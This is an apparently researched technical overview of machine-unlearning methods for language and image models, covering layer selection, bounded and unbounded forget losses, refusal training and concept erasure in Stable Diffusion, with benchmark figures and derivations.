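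The HiRM paper first trained only the first block, using a loss like RMU's on that block's own output. On prompts that tend to produce unsafe pictures, the rate of such pictures fell from 24.81 to 0.75 per cent, but on ordinary captions the CLIP score fell from 0.310 to 0.187. The paper attributes this drop in CLIP score to early blocks holding basic features that many concepts share, while the full meaning of a prompt forms only in later blocks. The final method, HiRM, therefore still trains only the first block but measures the loss at the last one. The paper reports that HiRM removes concepts with little effect on unrelated pictures.

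### Letting gradients choose the layers

Lee, Kim and Hwang took their choice of layer from earlier research. In *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, Cai, Tan and Asif (2024) compute which layer to change for each request. They apply their method, SLUG, mainly to CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into vectors and is trained so that the vectors of matching pairs point the same way. The forget loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the vectors of the target's pictures and captions, and unlearning increases this loss. The retain loss is CLIP's usual training loss on other pairs.

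SLUG computes both gradients once and gives every layer $l$ two scores:

$$\mathrm{Importance}(l)=\frac{\lVert\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}\rVert}{\lVert\theta_l\rVert},\qquad \mathrm{Alignment}(l)=\cos\big(\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal L_{\text{forget}},\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}\big)$$

SLUG scores each layer on importance and alignment. A small relative change to a layer with high importance has a large effect on the target, and changing a layer with low alignment should do little harm to the retain set. SLUG keeps the layers for which no other layer is better on both scores, picks one, and moves its weights a single step along the forget gradient. A ten-step binary search finds the step size.

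In tests on celebrity faces, the developer could remove the target by changing almost any layer, but the choice of layer determined how much other accuracy CLIP lost. SLUG reduced CLIP's accuracy at naming the target from 73 per cent to zero, while accuracy on other celebrities fell from 61.4 to 58.3 per cent. A single step on a randomly chosen layer also brought accuracy on the target to zero, but it reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of images of everyday objects, from 60.1 to 33.4 per cent. Choosing the layer by importance alone reduced it to 21.0 per cent. Updating all layers at once left ImageNet accuracy at 59.7 per cent, close to SLUG's 60.0, but accuracy on other celebrities was about five points lower than with SLUG.

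Ren and colleagues describe similar evidence from language models. In a controlled study, training randomly selected regions of the weights removed knowledge as effectively as training the regions thought to store it. A successful edit to a layer is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was stored there.

Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *RAZOR*, argue that a single layer is too few when a concept is spread across the model. They combine the two scores into one:

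$$\phi(l)=\frac{\lVert g_l^{f}\rVert}{\lVert\theta_l\rVert+\varepsilon}\,\big(1-\cos(g_l^{f},g_l^{r})\big)^{\alpha}$$

where $g_l^f$ and $g_l^r$ are the forget and retain gradients, $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the alignment term. RAZOR updates every layer or attention head above a threshold and, if too much of the target remains, adds the next-best layer and repeats, for at most six rounds. Its loss has forget and retain terms, plus a third that tracks how far the similarity between the target's pictures and captions has drifted from the original model's.

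Both papers report results on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark built on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that draws 20 kinds of object in 60 styles. The figures below are for removing one style at a time. "Removed" is how often pictures requested in the removed style no longer show that style, and the next two columns give accuracy on what the model should keep.

| Method | Removed (%) | Other styles (%) | Objects (%) | Time (s) | Memory (GB) |
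|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 6,163 | 17.8 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 434 | 5.1 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 88.5 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 350 | 17.9 |
| SLUG | 86.3 | 84.6 | 88.4 | 39 | 3.6 |
| RAZOR | 99.3 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 78 | 4.2 |

RAZOR's figures are the best in every column except the last two, but Ranjan and colleagues' numbers for the four older methods exactly match those in Cai and colleagues' paper, so the times may come from different machines. Their own tests on CLIP also suggest that adding layers round by round matters little. On small pictures of everyday objects, most of the benefit came from selecting layers, since accuracy on retained material was 89.0 per cent with the full method, 88.8 without the extra rounds and 78.0 without any selection.

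SLUG and RAZOR are also hard to place in the table of methods. For CLIP, the similarity of picture and caption is the model's output, so both methods use an output loss. In Stable Diffusion they edit the text encoder, and the same similarity is an internal quantity, computed before the U-Net runs. RAZOR's retain loss there is the ordinary error in predicted noise, so its objective measures the image model both before the U-Net and at the U-Net's output.

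### What the surveys' categories hide

*EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) sorts language-model unlearning methods by technique. One group restricts access to unwanted content without training on a forget loss, another overwrites particular associations, and the last trains the model with a specially designed loss. *LLM unbranding* (2026) uses nearly the same groups. Gradient ascent and RMU both belong to the last group, although gradient ascent measures words and RMU measures hidden states. *EvoMU* also presents a program in which a language model writes new unlearning losses, tests them and refines the best. The program allows only losses computed from the log-probabilities of answers, so it could not have produced RMU.

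Batorski and Swoboda also judge that edits to particular associations perform worse than trained losses. On the image benchmark above, UCE removed styles about as often as ESD but damaged the rest much more, so how the two methods rank depends on whether one measures removal or retention.

Sorting by the extent of the update has the opposite weakness. Feng and colleagues distinguish methods by whether they change all the weights, some of the weights, an added module or nothing. Under that scheme, ESD-x and UCE are both partial updates, although ESD-x trains on predictions over many steps and UCE solves an equation for each projection matrix. Surveys of image models often sort by component instead, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) does in its table of methods. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025) classifies a method called Few-shot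 Unlearning under the text encoder because the method changes the text encoder's weights, but its loss is computed at the U-Net's output, as the error in the predicted noise.

Qiu and colleagues group unlearning methods by whether they act during the original training, after it, or while the model is answering. A developer with a finished model can rule out the first group, but every method in the table of methods falls into the second.

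Ren and colleagues sort methods by intention, which is closer to what a customer or a court would ask about. They class gradient ascent as intended to remove knowledge and RMU as intended to suppress it. They acknowledge that a method may not achieve its intended result, citing a test in which a model treated with gradient ascent gave the correct answer when prompted with only part of the original question. Their classification also depends on which weights change. They argue that LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, cannot truly erase knowledge whatever the loss. By that rule, gradient ascent does not count as removal if a developer uses LoRA to save memory. Batorski and Swoboda use LoRA but then merge the added matrices into the model, which changes its weights.

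### What each choice costs

Gradient ascent needs a copy of the text being removed, which is easy to supply for one customer's records. UCE needs only words, such as an artist's name and the names of artists to keep. Forget-Me-Not needs a few pictures, and Zhang and colleagues used eight generated ones to remove nudity. SLUG is quick to run but needs more data. Cai and colleagues collected between 1,000 and 6,000 captioned pictures of each celebrity, and about 7,900 others for the retain set. Li and colleagues had to collect research papers to remove hazardous knowledge.

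Computing time depends heavily on settings. Zhang and colleagues reported 30 seconds for Forget-Me-Not, but it took 350 seconds on UnlearnCanvas. A loss on an early layer saves memory because training doesn't carry gradients back through the later layers, and Li and colleagues used this to apply RMU to larger models. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) still describes RMU as computationally demanding, since it needs gradients and repeated passes over both sets of data. SLUG avoids most of that computation by calculating its gradients only once.

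All these methods require access to the weights. A developer who can see only a model's output scores could subtract a second model's scores from them, as some methods in Ren and colleagues' survey do, but the original model would still contain the knowledge. Internal losses also depend on the architecture. Forget-Me-Not needs cross-attention, and Li and colleagues had to search for a suitable layer in each model and chose layer 7 in Zephyr-7B and layer 15 in Yi-34B.

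Small edits leave most of the model unchanged. Li and colleagues concede that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, because it changes only three layers. *LLM unbranding* notes that local edits often work poorly when the material to be removed is spread widely.

An edited text encoder can work in several image models, since many use the same one. Lee, Kim and Hwang could put their edited encoder into FLUX without further training. But the edit is easy to undo in Stable Diffusion 1.5, because its text encoder is a public CLIP model. Anyone who has the image model's files can put the original encoder back, and the U-Net can still draw whatever it could before.

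## Training a language model with a loss on its outputs

The simplest forget loss for a language model depends only on the probability of the text to be removed. Let $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the current model assigns to an answer $y$ after a prompt $x$, and $p_0(y\mid x)$ the probability that the original model assigned to it. For the bank customer, $x$ might be a question about her income and $y$ the sentence that states it. The main losses differ in how strongly they lower $p_\theta(y\mid x)$, when that effect weakens, and whether they train the model to write something else instead.

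### Gradient ascent

Researchers began with gradient ascent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, cite work by Joel Jang and colleagues from 2022 as an example and give the reasoning behind it: ordinary training lowered the model's error on the text, so raising the error again should roughly undo that training. The loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

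The effect of one update is easiest to see in the scores that the model's final softmax turns into probabilities. Let $z_c$ be the score of the correct next token, $p_c$ its probability, and $z_v$ and $p_v$ the same for any other token. Then

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_c)}{\partial z_c}=-(1-p_c),\qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_c)}{\partial z_v}=p_v$$

Ordinary training moves against this gradient. It raises the correct token's score by an amount proportional to $1-p_c$, so its updates shrink as $p_c$ approaches 1. Gradient ascent lowers the score by the same amount. For a memorised token with a probability of 0.95, the gradient has size 0.05. It grows to 0.5 at a probability of 0.5, to 0.99 at 0.01, and to almost exactly 1 at one in a million. Gradient ascent therefore makes small updates at first and reaches full strength only when the token is already improbable and needs no further unlearning.

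The loss has no stopping point either. Over those four probabilities, the error $-\log p_c$ rises from 0.05 to 0.7, 4.6 and 13.8. The error has no upper limit, so lowering the probability further always improves the loss.

The second derivative shows that gradient ascent raises each rival token's score in proportion to its current probability. The most likely rival therefore gains the most, and after enough steps it can end up with nearly all the probability. This is consistent with the repeated words that models often produce after this training. Because the model uses the same weights for all text, continued gradient ascent also damages the rest of its writing.

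Zhang and colleagues proved part of this for a much simpler model, a logistic classifier with nearly unrelated inputs and no more forget examples than input dimensions. Under gradient ascent, its weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps. In their TOFU experiments, Llama-2-7B collapsed quickly. When they tried to remove two of the 200 invented authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell steeply. With 10 or 20 authors to remove, it never reached 0.05, the level they took as meaningful forgetting, and adding ordinary training on the retain set did not prevent the fall. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when the peak came, which makes it hard for a developer to stop there.

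Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, saw the same collapse in a smaller and newer model, Llama 3.2 with one billion weights. Gradient ascent reduced TOFU's model utility to 0.000, and in a plotted run the error on the retain set rose into the hundreds within about ten steps. The utility figure comes from only one of the five starting models in their ablation, and the plotted run began from a model that another unlearning method had already modified. The results agree with the derivation, but they are weak evidence of how fast a model with no prior unlearning would fail.

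### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues took their replacement from preference training, in which a developer shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same question. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps only the worse answer, and the text to be forgotten plays that part. With $r=p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_0(y\mid x)$ for the answer's current probability divided by its original one, the loss is

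$$\mathcal L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D_f}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big]$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. Without the 1 inside the logarithm, this would be gradient ascent again, apart from a factor of two and a constant. With the 1, the loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight

$$W=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

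At the first step $r$ is 1, so $W$ is 1 and NPO makes the same update as gradient ascent. With $\beta=0.1$, once the answer is ten billion times less probable ($r=10^{-10}$), $r^{\beta}$ is 0.1 and $W$ is about 0.18. At $r=10^{-20}$, $W$ is about 0.02. For the customer's ten-token sentence, a fall in each token's probability from 0.95 to 0.5 makes $r$ about 0.0016 and $W$ 0.69. A larger $\beta$ weakens the update sooner. With $\beta=1$, the same fall would reduce $W$ to 0.003. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

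The weight also determines how far the model drifts over a long run. Let $u=-\log r$ measure how far the answer has fallen. Under gradient ascent, $u$ grows by a roughly constant amount per step once the answer is improbable. Under NPO the weight is then close to $2e^{-\beta u}$, so each step adds less than the one before, and solving for $u$ gives

$$u(t)\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+kt)$$

for some constant $k$ after $t$ steps. NPO still drifts without limit, but only as the logarithm of the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues proved the corresponding result for the weights of their simple classifier.

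*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) states that NPO's loss grows without bound, as it does in gradient ascent. This is wrong, because $\log(1+r^\beta)$ goes to zero as $r$ does. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) correctly states that the loss has a lower bound for any finite $\beta$. The damage that Gu and colleagues measured in NPO-trained models is real, but it must have another cause.

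On TOFU, with 20 authors to remove and results averaged over five runs, NPO with a retain loss was the only method Zhang and colleagues tested that both reached meaningful forget quality and kept most of the model's utility. With a heavier retain loss, they could remove 50 or even 90 per cent of the authors and keep utility above 0.55, whereas earlier methods had already failed at 10 per cent.

### SimNPO

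Because $r$ compares the model with its earlier self, NPO gives every forget example a weight of 1 at the start, whether the model knew the text by heart or hardly at all. It also keeps pushing on a text that was improbable from the beginning until the text is far less probable still. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) identifies this dependence on the original model as a bias that limits unlearning. Its alternative, SimNPO, leaves the original model out. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives the loss, which with the averaging over tokens written out is

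$$\mathcal L_{\text{SimNPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D_f}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\Big)\Big]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\gamma$ is a margin. Differentiating gives another weighted form of gradient ascent. If $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, the weight is

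$$W'=\frac{2e^{\gamma}\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+e^{\gamma}\bar p^{\,\beta}}$$

divided by the answer's length. With $\gamma=0$ and $\beta=2.5$, for instance, $W'$ is about 0.94 when the average token has a probability of 0.95, 0.30 at 0.5 and 0.006 at 0.1. The model therefore gets the strongest push on whatever it currently remembers best, and a long answer no longer counts as forgotten just because it has many tokens. A larger $\gamma$ keeps the push going to lower probabilities. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) accordingly describes $\gamma$ as a threshold.

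*Simplicity Prevails* reports that SimNPO outperformed NPO on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. The comparison by Yin and colleagues, again with 20 TOFU authors and the one-billion-weight model, looks more like a trade-off. Utility was 0.594 with SimNPO and 0.300 with NPO, but the SimNPO model also recalled more of the material it was meant to forget, averaging 0.533 across four measures of recall, against 0.296 with NPO. Utility alone is not enough to compare the methods, because a model that training had barely changed would also score well on it.

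### Where the bounded losses stop

A fading weight prevents the runaway, but the point where it fades does not depend on what a retrained model would do. In NPO, $r$ is a product over all the tokens in the answer. For a 60-token answer, $r$ reaches $10^{-10}$ when every token keeps 68 per cent of its original probability, or when one token falls to $10^{-10}$ of its original probability and the other 59 are unchanged. Yin and colleagues point out that all the tokens in an answer share one weight, so once the model has heavily suppressed any one of them, the loss stops lowering the probabilities of the rest.

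The result of training can be measured by the margin, which is the log-probability of the right token minus that of the most probable alternative, taken at the place in each answer where the model is least certain. A positive margin means that the model still ranks the right token first. In the one-billion-weight model, the retrained reference had an average margin of −4.01, so the top alternative was typically about 55 times as probable as the right token. The average was −2.03 after NPO, or about eight times as probable, and −0.59 after SimNPO. In the eight-billion-weight model, the average was −4.93 for the reference and +0.50 after SimNPO.

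Of the 42 combinations of 14 methods and three model sizes, 41 stopped above the reference. The exception was gradient ascent with a retain loss on the largest model, which lost most of its general ability. Yin and colleagues call this pattern the margin cliff and connect it to how easily removed facts return after further training. A fading gradient can't fully explain the pattern, because several of the methods have gradients that don't fade and still stopped in the same range. They argue that forget and retain texts share much of their wording, so the retain loss keeps high the same scores that the forget loss pushes down. For the methods without a fading gradient, they assume this effect rather than derive it from the loss, and check it against the trained models.

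### Gibberish and lost ability

The bound limits how hard a loss pushes the model, but it doesn't affect what the model writes in place of the removed answer. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) counted how often this replacement was gibberish. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on TOFU, removed 20 authors with each method in three separate runs, and asked all 400 questions about those authors. The overlap scores below compare the model's answers with the right ones. "Gradient difference" is gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retain set, and DareU is their own method.

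| Model | Overlap, removed authors | Overlap, kept authors | Gibberish (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0 |
| Retrained reference | 0.381 | 0.917 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.001 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 0.419 | 0.601 | 0 |
| NPO | 0.286 | 0.318 | 23.6 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.028 | 0.804 | 0 |
| DareU | 0.407 | 0.797 | 4.1 |

Gradient ascent failed on every question, typically by repeating one token. NPO's typical failure was milder. It began a sensible answer about civil engineering and then repeated one sentence about discipline. Lu and colleagues don't explain how they decided what was gibberish, and their example from DareU is a readable list of book titles that repeats the same few words. The smaller percentages are therefore approximate.

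One comparison in the table does not fit the theory well. Gradient difference, which contains the unbounded loss, produced no gibberish, while the bounded NPO produced it on almost a quarter of the questions. Whether the forget loss is bounded can evidently matter less than what it is combined with and how long training lasts. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, NPO instead removed too little. Its overlap on the removed authors was still 0.640, far above the retrained model's 0.375. Even so, it lost ability on the kept authors.

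Lu and colleagues also give a reason to expect gibberish from a model trained with any loss that only drives a probability down. They used the original model's log-likelihood to score three replies to a TOFU question about which book shows the influence of an author's father, a radiologist. The original model's own correct reply scored −0.007, the retrained model's reply, which named a different book, scored −0.998, and the word "keen" repeated over and over scored −1.50. Judged only by how unlikely it is, the gibberish is a better reply than the retrained model's. NPO has the same fault because its loss also falls whenever the right answer becomes less probable, although its fading weight reduces the pressure to lower that probability further.

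The damage extends to ordinary questions. Gu and colleagues tested publicly released models that other researchers had trained to unlearn hazardous biology, and counted their correct answers to a set of general-knowledge questions. The original Zephyr-7B got 1,591 right. After NPO it got 53 right, and the share of instructions it followed fell from 99 per cent to zero. After SimNPO it got 1,332 right and followed 95.4 per cent of instructions. On a second model, with eight billion weights, SimNPO did worse than NPO, cutting the count from 1,720 to 39, while NPO cut it to 519. Both losses are bounded, so bounding a loss does not guarantee that the model remains usable. The SimNPO model with 39 correct answers still scored 55.8 per cent on MMLU, compared with 63.8 before unlearning, so the multiple-choice test largely concealed the worst of the damage.

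### Training towards "I don't know"

A developer can avoid the question of where the probability goes by supplying the replacement. The IDK loss pairs each forget question with a refusal $\tilde y$ drawn from a list of phrases such as "I don't know" and applies ordinary training:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{IDK}}=\mathbb E_{x\in\mathcal D_f}\big[-\log p_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)\big]$$

Each update raises the scores of the refusal's tokens in proportion to one minus their probabilities, so the updates shrink as the model learns to refuse. This loss therefore can't diverge as gradient ascent does. But it lowers the right answer's probability only indirectly, by giving the refusal most of the probability at the start of the reply. If a reply has already begun with "She writes", the loss does not directly lower the probability of "historical fiction" coming next.

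Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the preference training from which NPO comes, can use the refusal as the better answer and the forget text as the worse one. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* describes building the pairs in this way. With $\tilde r$ for the refusal's probability divided by its original value, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac1\beta\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(\beta\log\tilde r-\beta\log r)\big]$$

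Each DPO update makes the refusal more likely and the right answer less likely, and scales both changes by the same weight, $r^\beta/(r^\beta+\tilde r^{\,\beta})$. This weight starts at one half and shrinks as the refusal becomes more likely or the right answer less likely. If "I don't know" initially had a probability of, say, $10^{-10}$, and training makes it almost certain, then with $\beta=0.1$ the weight is at most 0.09, even if the probability of the right answer has hardly changed. DPO can therefore stop for the same reason as IDK, when the model refuses to answer but the fact is still in the model.

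In the table above, the model that Lu and colleagues trained to refuse in this way produced no gibberish and kept most of its ability on the other authors. Its overlap of 0.028 on the removed authors is far below the retrained model's 0.381, because a refusal shares almost no words with any answer. Zhang and colleagues found that refusals also spread to common-sense questions, which models trained with IDK or DPO answered with "I don't know."

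Gu and colleagues tested whether models that refuse in this way still have the knowledge. They trained models to refuse questions about hazardous biology and then tested the same knowledge by multiple choice. Their eight-billion-weight model scored 71.1 per cent before training and 70.7 per cent after, so the knowledge was intact. The model declined only 15 per cent of open questions, and it kept to only about a third of those refusals when asked whether it was really sure it didn't know. Refusals were also unstable when the knowledge was removed first. Gu and colleagues applied RMU, which scrambles hidden states, to Zephyr-7B and then trained it to refuse. It declined 63 per cent of questions at first, but only 26 per cent both at first and after the follow-up.

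A second test found false refusals in models that had never been trained to refuse. Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, E, "I don't know", to the hazardous multiple-choice questions. After NPO, the eight-billion-weight model chose E 71.0 per cent of the time. When they replaced the text of E with "I like the weather in California", the model chose it 71.1 per cent of the time. On Zephyr-7B, they moved the special option to random positions, and the NPO model's choice of "I don't know" fell to 19.2 per cent, about the rate expected by chance. Training had pushed the model away from the other four letters, so it chose the one that remained. A developer who measured only the first rate would have wrongly reported that the model admits ignorance.

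After unlearning, a model may give a fluent wrong answer instead of refusing or producing gibberish. Asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, a model treated with RMU invented a description of the drug, while the NPO model repeated odd tokens. Output losses can also lead to invention. Zhang and colleagues show that a model trained using NPO with a retain loss gives well-formed replies with the wrong facts. They count this as success because a retrained model does the same. When Lu and colleagues asked a retrained model about the radiologist's influence, it named a book, "The X-Ray of Shadows", that is not in the right answer.

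Two reasonable standards conflict. Gu and colleagues call an invented substitute dishonest and want the model to admit that it doesn't know. But matching the retrained reference may require inventing an answer, since language models often guess when they lack a fact. Honest refusal seems clearly better for drug safety, but the choice is less clear for the bank customer because, as Lu and colleagues point out, refusing only the questions about certain people reveals who asked for removal. A developer could avoid both problems by training the model to admit ignorance about unknown people in general, but that would change the whole model, not just how it treats the forget set.

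Gu and colleagues' remedy works on hidden states instead of outputs. On text the model should forget, it steers the hidden states towards the pattern they take when the model declines a question it can't answer. When this was applied after RMU, the model refused 61 per cent of questions in the first round and 45 per cent in both rounds. In a longer test, the refusal rate fell from 64 per cent to 25 per cent over five rounds of asking. Without RMU first, the model refused only about 2 per cent and kept its full accuracy on the hazardous questions.

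### Repairs to the forget loss

Smoothed gradient ascent mixes the reversed training with ordinary training on harmless answers. In the simplest case, with a share $s$ for one harmless token $h$ at the same position as the token to be forgotten, the loss is

$$(1-s)\log p_c-s\log p_h$$

The probability that the correct token loses can now go to sensible alternatives, which should reduce gibberish. But the loss still has no lower limit for any $s$ below 1, and the gradient on the correct token's score approaches $1-s$ as $p_c$ goes to zero. Smoothing therefore slows the loss's fall but doesn't stop it.

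Token-selective losses apply the forget term only to the tokens that carry the information. In the customer's sentence, they might apply it to the figure for her income but not to "her", "is" or "a year". This should protect ordinary grammar, and in NPO it would also stop the common words from counting towards $r$. Measurements by Yin and colleagues suggest why selection could help. After their 14 methods, some answer tokens had probabilities below one in a hundred thousand, while the average over all answer tokens was still between 0.29 and 0.83. But each selected token keeps its gradient from the underlying loss, so selective gradient ascent can still diverge on the figure. The method also needs a reliable way to find the right tokens, and a fact about someone's life may not be contained in any single token.

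A loss can have a target other than zero. In UNDIAL, the target is the original model's next-token distribution with the correct token's score lowered by a fixed amount. If $q_c$ is the correct token's probability in that target, the gradient on its score is $p_c-q_c$, which is zero when the model matches the target. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, UNDIAL kept utility at 0.574 but ended with a margin of −0.14, even further from the reference than SimNPO. A fixed reduction is safe, but it may not be the right size for a given fact. Another loss maximises the entropy of the model's predictions on forget text, which also has a limit, reached when every token is equally likely. The model Gu and colleagues trained this way still answered 1,496 general-knowledge questions correctly and followed 98.4 per cent of instructions. It refused only 3.6 per cent of the hazardous questions, which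 is unsurprising, since a model at the limit would write random tokens.

Yin and colleagues' own repair, Margin Calibration, takes its target from the retrained reference. It runs for a short time after another method and adds a loss on each answer token's margin $m$:

$$\frac1\kappa\log\big(1+e^{\kappa(m-m_{\text{ref}})}\big)$$

where $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's margin for that token and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the push switches off. Its strength is $\sigma(\kappa(m-m_{\text{ref}}))$, close to 1 above the target and close to 0 below it, so it doesn't fade merely because the token has become improbable. In the one-billion-weight model, it took 13 of the 14 methods past the reference and lowered what the models recalled in all 14.

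It also lowered the margin much too far, to an average over the methods of 30.8 nats below the reference's, and utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11. The AUC of a membership inference attack based on the model's loss went from 0.85 to 0.17, but an attacker can reverse the guesses to get 0.83, so the removed records were still easy to identify. Only two of the 14 models passed TOFU's test of similarity to the reference, up from none. General ability held up better than utility, at least in the two larger models, where MMLU stayed within three points for 11 of the 14 methods. The target also requires a retrained model, and the version that works without one reduced utility further, to 0.07.

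Partial model collapse aims to remove an answer without training on it. A model trained repeatedly on its own output produces less varied output, and this method causes that effect deliberately, for the forget questions only. The model answers each question several times, the developer keeps the answers that seem least informative, and ordinary training makes those more probable. Because the model wrote the training text, its output should stay fluent, and the gradient shrinks as the model learns that text. But if the model gives the correct income 999 times out of 1,000, a handful of samples will probably all contain it, and training on any of them would reinforce it. Like IDK, the method doesn't directly train the model against the correct answer, so a developer should test it with multiple-choice questions and by prompting with the opening words of that answer, as well as with the original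 question.

DareU also trains on the model's own answers, and its results are published. Lu and colleagues first train a small classifier to recognise whose data an answer draws on. The language model then answers the forget questions, and reinforcement learning makes an answer more probable the less the classifier links it to the person who asked for removal. The classifier's score runs from 0 to 1 and should be 0 for every example, whereas the right probability differs from fact to fact. For the radiologist question, the original answer scored 0.9998, the repeated "keen" 0.28 and the retrained model's invented book 0.006, so here the fluent answer scored better than the repeated word.

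On TOFU, DareU came closest to the retrained model overall, and rewording the questions didn't bring the answers back. DareU took 471 seconds, compared with 137 for NPO and 1,224 for retraining. The second, harder test used 400 abstracts of scientific papers, which the model had to continue from their openings. Overlap with the true text was 0.825 for the original model, 0.172 for the retrained model and 0.456 for DareU. A membership inference attack scored 0.88 on the DareU model and 0.58 on the retrained one, which means that much of the removed text was still detectable.

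## Training an image model with a loss on its predictions

In a diffusion model, an output loss is computed on the predicted noise. The simplest choice is again gradient ascent, and again the error grows without limit, because training can always raise it by making the predicted noise larger. Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025), in *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, describe how this noise grows until the model forgets the data it should keep. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, capped the error and penalised changes to the weights, but the model still produced noisier pictures the longer they trained it.

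A developer can avoid the runaway by giving the model a definite prediction to match. The error reaches zero when the model makes that prediction, so training can stop there. These methods differ mainly in which prediction the model is trained to match.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced ESD in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They built its target from classifier-free guidance, a technique that image software already uses to make pictures follow a prompt. At each denoising step the software runs the model once with the prompt $c$ and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

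$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t,t)+\alpha\,[\epsilon(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon(x_t,t)]$$

The strength $\alpha$ is greater than 1, for example 7.5. ESD reverses the sign of the difference and trains the model to make the result its ordinary prediction for the prompt:

$$\text{target}=\epsilon^{*}_{\varnothing}-\eta\,\big(\epsilon^{*}_{c}-\epsilon^{*}_{\varnothing}\big)$$

Here $\epsilon^{*}_{c}$ and $\epsilon^{*}_{\varnothing}$ are the predictions of a frozen copy of the original model with and without the prompt, and $\eta$ sets how strongly training pushes the model away from the prompt. For example, if the original model predicts 0.2 for one number in the noise without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "Van Gogh", the prompt adds 0.3. With $\eta=1$ the training target is $0.2-0.3=-0.1$, and with $\eta=3$ it is $-0.7$.

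The difference points towards pictures that fit the prompt better. Subtracting it amounts to dividing the probability the model normally gives each picture $x$ by $p(c\mid x)^\eta$, where $p(c\mid x)$ is the chance that $x$ shows the concept. In a supplement, Gandikota (2023) amplified the difference tenfold and decoded it as a picture, and the style was plainly visible.

ESD needs no training pictures. At each step, the model being trained partly generates a picture from the prompt. The frozen copy then makes its two predictions for that picture, and an update moves the trained model towards the target. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 such steps.

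Guidance then magnifies what the model has learned. Suppose the model matches the target exactly and still predicts 0.2 without a prompt. At $\alpha=7.5$, guidance gives $0.2+7.5\times0.3=2.45$ for the original model and $0.2-7.5\times0.3=-2.05$ for the new one, so a request for Van Gogh now steers the picture away from the style as strongly as it used to steer towards it.

The results of a small user study fit this. Thirteen people rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture was by the same artist as five real works. Real works by the artist scored 3.85 on average, works by a similar human artist 3.16, and the original model's imitations 3.21. After ESD, the imitations scored 1.12, far below the similar artist's works. Pictures in no particular style might also have scored low, so the scores don't show whether ESD steers away from a style or only leaves it out.

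### Which weights to train

Gandikota and colleagues based the split between ESD-x (cross-attention) and ESD-u (the other layers) on a comparison of two similar pictures of a car, one with "car" in the prompt and one without. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt included the word, whereas self-attention, which connects parts of the picture to each other, contributed in both cases.

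ESD-x is the better choice for removing a named style. It removed Van Gogh's style when a prompt named him and barely affected other painters' styles, while ESD-u also removed features of his style from pictures in other artists' styles. The narrower effect is an advantage because other painters may want the model to keep their styles.

Nudity calls for the opposite approach, because a model can produce it from prompts that never mention it. On 4,703 prompts chosen because they tend to produce inappropriate pictures, a detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD-u reduced that to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on data filtered to remove explicit pictures, still produced 417. The filter was imperfect, so this model is not strictly a retrained reference.

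Whole classes of object were harder to remove. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to remove ten classes, one at a time. On average, a classifier's recognition rate fell from 78.2 to 12.6 per cent for the removed class, and from 78.2 to 63.2 per cent for the nine classes they wanted to keep. Removing "French horn" worked almost perfectly but distorted the other classes most. Recognition of "church" fell only from 73.8 to 54.2 per cent, because the model stopped drawing crosses but still drew churches.

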